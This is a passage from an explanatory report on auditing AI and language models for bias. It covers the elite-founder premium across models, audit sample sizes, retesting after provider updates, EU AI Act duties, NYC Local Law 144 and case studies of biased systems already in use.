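In October 2026, six models each judged pitches for six startups. The elite premium was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations and statistically significant in 33. All three exceptions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of the other models, the largest premium was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest, so a test with one pitch gives only a rough estimate of a bias's size.

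### Whether the recommendations work

Facchini recommends auditing whole classes of models instead of single ones, because a bias that many models share can remain after each one is replaced. The elite premium partly supports this argument, since someone who knew the 2025 results could have predicted that the 2026 models would favour elite founders, but not by how much. If a regulator had set an upper limit of €20,000 on the premium, OpenAI's older model would have passed and its successor would have failed.

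The study is also weak evidence that other biases are shared. Facchini chose elite education because the test required an effect that was large and present in every model, and developed the theory after the first two rounds. A class audit is a good way to decide what to look for in a new model, but the organisation still has to test that model, especially if the audit found no bias, because a new model can have a flaw that earlier models didn't.

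Facchini also recommends retesting whenever the provider changes the model. Organisations need to know about changes in time to do this, and providers' practices make that difficult. OpenAI and Mistral state that they give six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, but OpenAI gave three months for GPT-4.1, and Mistral gave three for its older model. (OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons.) Google states no minimum notice period for stable versions. Since 8 October 2026, it has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a change it disclosed in a changelog. None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

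Some changes may be unannounced. Between September and October 2026, the elite premium in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from about €37,000 to about €71,000, while the model name in the responses stayed the same. Facchini cannot tell whether this was noise or a lasting change. An organisation that retested only after announcements would have missed the rise, and its version records would not have shown it. Organisations therefore also need to test regularly.

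### Audits that can only query the model

An outside auditor often has to pay for each request or work within a request limit, so it makes sense to stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The sequential method from Pitsiorlas and colleagues does this. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also measured how much it helps to see more of the model's output. An auditor may see only the model's decisions, or also the probabilities behind them, or the raw scores from which the model calculates those probabilities. The table shows the average number of cases used to test one income-prediction model against a margin of 5 points.

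| What the auditor sees | Flag rates (true gap 9.2 points) | True positive rates (true gap 2.0 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 2,349, gap above the margin | 2,711, gap within the margin |
| Probabilities | 2,157, gap above the margin | 1,060, gap within the margin |
| Raw scores | 708, gap above the margin | 3,329, usually inconclusive |

Using raw scores reduced the resources needed to test flag rates by more than two-thirds but made the other test worse. Audits based on probabilities or raw scores compare group averages of those values instead of decisions, so their conclusions can differ from those of an audit of the decisions.

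The sequential test can stop early, but when the auditor saw only decisions, it was sometimes inconclusive about this model's flag rates. In the same setting, a test that always used 4,000 cases gave the correct verdict every time.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested fixed models that make yes-or-no predictions. A language model may change during an audit, which would mix the results of two models. The auditor should record the model version listed in each response and start again if it changes. Sending the cases in random order also helps, because an unannounced change will then affect both groups about equally. The betting tests described earlier also suit this work.

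### Audits that allow for updates

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) examines an audit that remains useful after the owner updates the model. The owner gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and describes the set of models it might switch to. In a "weak" audit, the auditor estimates the gap in flag rates and finds one model in that set with the same gap, or as close to it as the set allows. In a "strong" audit, the auditor finds every model in the set that keeps the gap the same, and the owner can then switch to any of them.

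For a weak audit of a finite set, the number of cases that is always enough is roughly:

18 / error² × ln(8 × number of possible models / chance of failure)

With an allowed error of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, this gives about 70,000 cases for 100 possible models and about 103,000 for 10,000. Allowing a hundred times as many possible models raises the requirement by less than half, but halving the allowed error quadruples it. These figures cover the worst case, and an auditor may need far fewer cases in practice. When flag rates are near 50%, about 1,500 cases, split equally between two groups, are enough to measure the gap in one fixed model to within 5 points.

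For infinite sets of possible models, the number of cases needed depends on how many different ways the models can treat the two groups. Ajarra and Basu call their measure of this the SP dimension, after statistical parity. For example, models that separate flagged from unflagged people with a straight line can flag three people in eight ways. If two of those people are from one group and one is from the other, the eight patterns amount to only five different ways of treating the groups. Estimating the gap can therefore take less information than learning everything the model does. If the possible models can produce any pattern of flags on arbitrarily large samples, no finite number of cases is enough.

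Ajarra and Basu tested the method by replacing a simple model with a neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With 1,000 cases, their estimates of the gap were off by 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on student data, both more than the half-point tolerance they had set.

They leave language models to future work. Their method depends on the owner describing the model's possible updates in advance, and none of the provider practices that Facchini documents come close to that. Until providers describe updates this way, an organisation should assume that an audit covers only the version the auditor tested.

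### Developers' tests of their own models

Developers can test for bias on a much larger scale than outsiders, because they have the models and their users' conversations. An early example is OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, which summarises a 2024 study of how the chatbot's answers vary with the user's name. The study covered six language models and 66 tasks, using names associated with two genders and four races or ethnicities. It found subtle but systematic differences between groups. It mainly covered text conversations in English and common US names. OpenAI also acknowledges that many users don't give their names, and that other information about them probably affects the answers.

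For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI reports a narrower test that compares only male and female names. The user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as "Write a fairytale." An older model, GPT-4o, rates the differences between the answers for harmful stereotypes. The test uses more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because another older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased answers to them.

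OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary conversations, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in normal use. A measured difference of 3%, for example, would become 0.3%. Dividing by ten may be wrong for a new model. If its bias were only three times as common on these prompts as in ordinary use, the right figure would be 1%. Prompts that exposed bias in an older model may also miss new kinds of bias.

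For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used de-identified conversations resembling normal traffic to estimate how often the model produces content that breaks the company's rules. Testers could extend this method to bias by repeating such requests with different names or by comparing error rates between languages.

Readers also need to know which version of a model a published score describes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from 6 August, introduced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, while the July version stayed in the coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores for earlier models may come from later versions than those OpenAI tested at launch. Graders and datasets also change, so a lower bias score in a newer document does not establish that the model has improved.

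### When to retest

An organisation can run full tests after known changes and short tests at regular intervals. A full test uses all the cases, names and groups from the original audit, and a short test uses a fixed sample of them.

| Event | Test |
|---|---|
| The provider announces that it will retire the model | Full test of the old model and its successor on the same day, before switching |
| The provider redirects the name to another model | Full test, as for a new model |
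| The version reported in responses changes | Short test the same day, then a full test |
| The provider announces a change to safety filters or default settings | Short test, then a full test if results shift |
| The organisation changes its instructions, settings or source documents | Full test of the old and new set-ups |
| The system gets a new use, language or group of users | Full test with new cases |
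| No known change | Short test every month and a full test every six months |

The intervals in the last row are a starting point, and high-risk uses may need shorter ones. At the start, the organisation should also run the full test several times on different days to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

A short test detects only large changes. In the interview example, 50 applications would measure the gap to within 5.5 points. Monthly results can be combined in a cumulative sum chart or a betting test, which can detect smaller changes over time. Facchini calculates that even a test with 5,400 requests per run and 36 names could reliably detect a change in GPT-4.1's elite premium only if the change exceeded about 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly €6,500.

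An organisation should test a fallback in advance, because a model can become unavailable before a retest is possible. Anthropic's Fable models, for example, were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026. An organisation that runs its own copy of a downloadable model avoids this risk because it decides when the model changes, but it still has to retest after its own updates.

### Which records to keep

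For each response, in tests and in live use, the organisation should record:

- the model name it requested, the name the provider returned and any version code
- the date, time, product and hosting company
- the settings, such as the degree of randomness and the amount of reasoning
- the exact request and the full response

With each test, it should also keep the list of cases and names, the rules for turning answers into results, and dated copies of the provider's documentation, since providers edit these pages. OpenAI, for instance, corrected some of GPT-6 Astra's health scores 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test.

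Live records contain personal data, so the organisation has to restrict access to them and set a date for deleting them. It can keep the version details longer than the conversations.

Missing records limited Facchini's own study. OpenAI's usage history no longer reached back to September 2025, so only the original program code supports the claim that GPT-4.1 gave the first round of answers. But Facchini had saved the text of every request, which ruled out a change in wording as the cause of the different results.

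## What the law requires and how much monitoring takes place

Laws against discrimination apply to decisions made with AI, but few of them require an organisation to check its own system for bias. The European Union (EU) wrote such duties into its AI Act and has since postponed most of them. In the United States, the duties depend on the product, the state and sometimes the city.

### The EU AI Act

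The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. It lists the uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring, credit, education and welfare, along with products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and some fall on the deployer, which uses it.

Under the current text of Article 10, given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, a provider must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. It must take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and identify gaps in the data. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used, and suit the place and setting of use. The Act does not define "sufficiently", so it is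 unclear whether the eye screening dataset, with 15 positive cases from one group, would meet the requirement.

Article 15, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. It is less clear whether this covers a model that its provider retrains by hand once a year. Article 10 helps because it calls for particular attention to bias in data that earlier outputs have influenced.

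According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, after release the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The article covers bias only through the Act's other requirements and does not mention groups or gaps between them. The provider chooses the measure, the time window and the tolerance margin. It may also depend on deployers for the data, since deployers are usually the ones who learn the outcomes.

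The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 10 and 15, for listed uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 15, for products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 72, monitoring after release | 2 August 2026 |
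| Article 4a, permission to use sensitive data to find bias | 27 July 2026 |

Article 72 therefore already formally applies, but the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check do not. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which will include a voluntary template instead of the binding one the original Act provided for.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For example, a company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged can keep selling it to private employers without ever meeting Articles 10 and 15. The exemption continues even if a gap between groups opens later because different people apply.

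### Permission to use sensitive data

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not special categories, so measuring gaps by sex or age does not require this permission. For the special categories, the AI Act already gave providers of high-risk systems a limited right to use the data to find and correct bias. Article 4a extends that right to deployers, and to providers of other AI systems and models. The lender that wanted to compare approval rates by ethnicity can now rely on it, if the processing is strictly necessary and all of these conditions are met:

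- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- technical limits prevent reuse, and the organisation applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation
- only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access
- no other party receives the data or gains access to them
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
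- its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data were not enough

For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, the possible bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies recommended in a joint opinion of January 2026 that such processing be strictly necessary and clearly defined.

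Two of the conditions make long-term monitoring harder. An organisation has to delete the group data once it has corrected a gap, but it needs such data to check whether the gap has returned. It can keep totals that identify nobody and collect new group data for the next check. The ban on access by other parties, read literally, rules out giving individual records to an outside auditor. A separate team inside the organisation could still hold the data and share only counts.

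Article 4a permits checks for bias but does not require them, so a deployer that chooses not to measure its error rates by ethnicity does not breach it.

### The draft European standard

Technical standards will fill in much of what the Act leaves open. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, one cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management, was cited in the Journal in October 2026. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. It opened for public comment in October, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN, dates the draft to November.

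*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes what the draft would require. Providers would have to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure for each risk, and set their tolerances before testing. They would record these choices in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. According to the draft, a system cannot satisfy every measure of fairness at once.

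The provider would also have to show that a system is acceptable, so a lack of evidence would count against the system. This rule is strict when a group is small. In the earlier example with 40 cases in the smaller group, the measured gap was zero but the true gap could have been as large as 15 points, so the system would fail with a tolerance of 5 points. But the provider sets the tolerance, and the system would pass with a tolerance of 16 points. How strict the standard is will depend on whether authorities challenge generous tolerances.

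Testing would be compulsory for the data and the system's output, but only recommended for real-world outcomes. In Allegheny County, a test of the output alone would have shown the 18-point gap in the tool's recommendations but not the smaller gap in workers' decisions. The public would not see the bias profile, and Napolitano notes that most providers of systems for listed high-risk uses will assess their own compliance.

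The text could become final quickly because CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, adopted a temporary fast track for AI standards. If the vote at the comment stage is positive, they can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request in late November for more openness in how these organisations work.

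### Federal and state rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before sale. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that manufacturers report performance by subgroup and describe how they will monitor it after release, but guidance is not binding. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. These reports cover single events, and each missed case can look like an ordinary error, so the reports may never reveal a lower true positive rate in one group. A 2024 federal rule on discrimination in health care gave hospitals until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use attributes such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

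Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) describes the new act, SB 26-189, which the governor approved on 14 May 2026. The act covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. According to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, it drops the old law's impact assessments and its duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. From 1 January 2027, developers must instead give technical documentation to the organisations that use their tools. Consumers must be told that a tool was involved and can ask for an explanation of an adverse outcome. These disclosures may help someone who suspects discrimination, but an explanation of one person's outcome cannot show whether outcomes differ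 between groups.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concerned AI auditors. AB 1405 proposed that auditors enrol with the state and that the state collect reports of auditor misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to assess AI systems. As introduced, neither bill required organisations to monitor their systems for bias.

Federal employment law has long covered disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient business justification. An AI model can have this effect without anyone intending it. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Workers can still sue over disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. The American Bazaar's *Stanford study reveals bias toward Black and Asian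 applicants in AI hiring* (2026) reports one such case, in which a federal judge ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against applicants. The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that the tools were biased. With less federal enforcement, applicants have to find more of the evidence themselves, and they rarely have access to the data.

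### What a yearly hiring audit computes

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is one of the few laws that require a regular bias test. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor cannot be anyone who helped develop or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the company that uses or sells it.

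The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws may then apply.

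Here is an invented tool that screens applicants for two jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 250 of 500 (50%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 250 of 500 (50%) | 175 of 500 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 475 of 1,000 (47.5%) | 0.95 |

The combined ratio looks harmless, although the tool selects members of B for finance jobs much less often than members of A.

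The impact ratio is a test of statistical parity, so it requires no data on outcomes and cannot show whether the tool overlooks good candidates more often in one group. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a dataset of a million applicants, that could exclude a group of 19,000, which is more than enough to measure. A minimum number of people would be a better rule than a minimum share.

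### A hiring tool that passes when its results are pooled

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied a real counterpart to the invented example. It covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all made through pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

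Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled all the applications and found no difference large enough to raise concern under US standards. Bommasani and colleagues reproduced that result, then tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

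| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Positions that disadvantaged Black applicants received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and positions that disadvantaged Asian applicants received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, presents these as shares of applicants, but the paper reports shares of applications.) If the models for those positions had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward. The gaps arose even though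 pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model and the games contained no names or other obvious signs of race.

City guidance for Local Law 144 appears to tell auditors to merge data from different positions and employers, which would hide these results. Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing each position separately, but each test then covers far fewer people. An average position in their data had about 2,400 applications, perhaps 86 of them from people who identified as Black. A sample of that size gives the group's selection rate to within about 11 percentage points, and the four-fifths limit is only about 12 points below the pooled rate for White applicants. An audit should therefore publish each position's ratio with the number of applicants and a confidence interval, and state which positions had too few people to test.

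The study has other limits. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and those who did may differ from the rest. The data end in 2022 and come from one company with an unusual method, so the results may not apply to software that reads CVs. The researchers could not see whom employers hired or who would have done the job well. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law.

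Testing each position separately would also miss people whom the tool rejects for every position they apply for. Among applicants to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent of each other.

### How much monitoring takes place

The law in New York has produced few public audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research* presents a study of the law's first months by Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports. Investigators checked 391 employers and found audit results from 18. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used tools the law covers, and employers can decide for themselves that a tool is exempt, for example because staff have enough say in the decision.

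Enforcement has been light. An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The low number is unsurprising, because applicants seldom know that a tool rejected them. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

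In health care, a review by Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), cited by Dolin and colleagues, examined public summaries of 692 FDA-registered AI devices approved up to 2023. Only 9% of the summaries included plans for surveillance after release, though the true share could be higher because some manufacturers may monitor their products without mentioning it there. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. Published research has a similar gap, since only 14% of the radiology studies that Walston and colleagues reviewed gave usable results by group.

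Hospitals do somewhat more. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, 65% of which used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, but only 44% had checked for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a "check" could mean anything from one comparison of men and women to a full evaluation with confidence intervals. The 44% is therefore probably an upper limit on the share that measure gaps between groups as carefully as earlier sections recommend.

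### Bias found in systems already in use

British police can search for a suspect's face among the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the government and published its results in December 2025. It measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database returned a false match. At one of the lower settings, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men, a difference that the combined figure does not show.

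Police leaders had known about the bias for more than a year. The Guardian reported that they raised the matching threshold after early results in September 2024, then reversed this the following month because forces complained that they were losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Police forces already had a legal reason to test such software. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had not done enough to check for itself whether the software was biased by race or sex.

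An outside campaign group, Global Witness, found the bias in Facebook's job advertising by placing ads that did not target either sex. In France, women made up 93% of the people shown an ad for preschool teachers and 6% of those shown one for mechanics. Napolitano reports that the Dutch human rights institute ruled the system discriminatory in February 2025, and that the French equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October. Meta rejected the French decision, arguing that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested in an ad. With this argument, Meta accepts the measured difference but disputes that it is unfair.

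### Whether audits can question a system's purpose

Critics object that auditors take a system's goal as given. An auditor who compares selection rates at pymetrics does not ask whether online games are a sensible way to choose an accountant. The objection also applies to the draft European standard, whose scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients opposed any use of an algorithm to check applicants, and equal error rates would not have addressed their objection. A good audit result can even make a questionable system harder to oppose, because its owner can cite it.

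The objection is strongest against audits with a fixed formula, such as New York's. Other auditors have challenged the goal itself. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that predicting cost was the wrong goal by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' illnesses as well as their costs. An organisation can ask its auditor to make the same kind of comparison, and to hear from the people affected before deciding what to measure.

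A narrow audit can also give others evidence to dispute the system's goal. In a US employment case, an employer can be required to show that its selection method is related to the job if adverse impact is proved, and the audit did not address that question. Global Witness had no power to change Facebook's system, but two public bodies relied on its findings. People outside the organisation can use an audit in this way only if they have access to the results. Bommasani and colleagues had an agreement that gave pymetrics no veto over their research. They want legislators to consider requiring such access, since companies may stop offering it after critical findings. In the EU, the amended AI Act lets equality bodies obtain documents about a system through the authorities that supervise the market. These documents could include the bias profile, but rejected applicants would have no right to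 see it.
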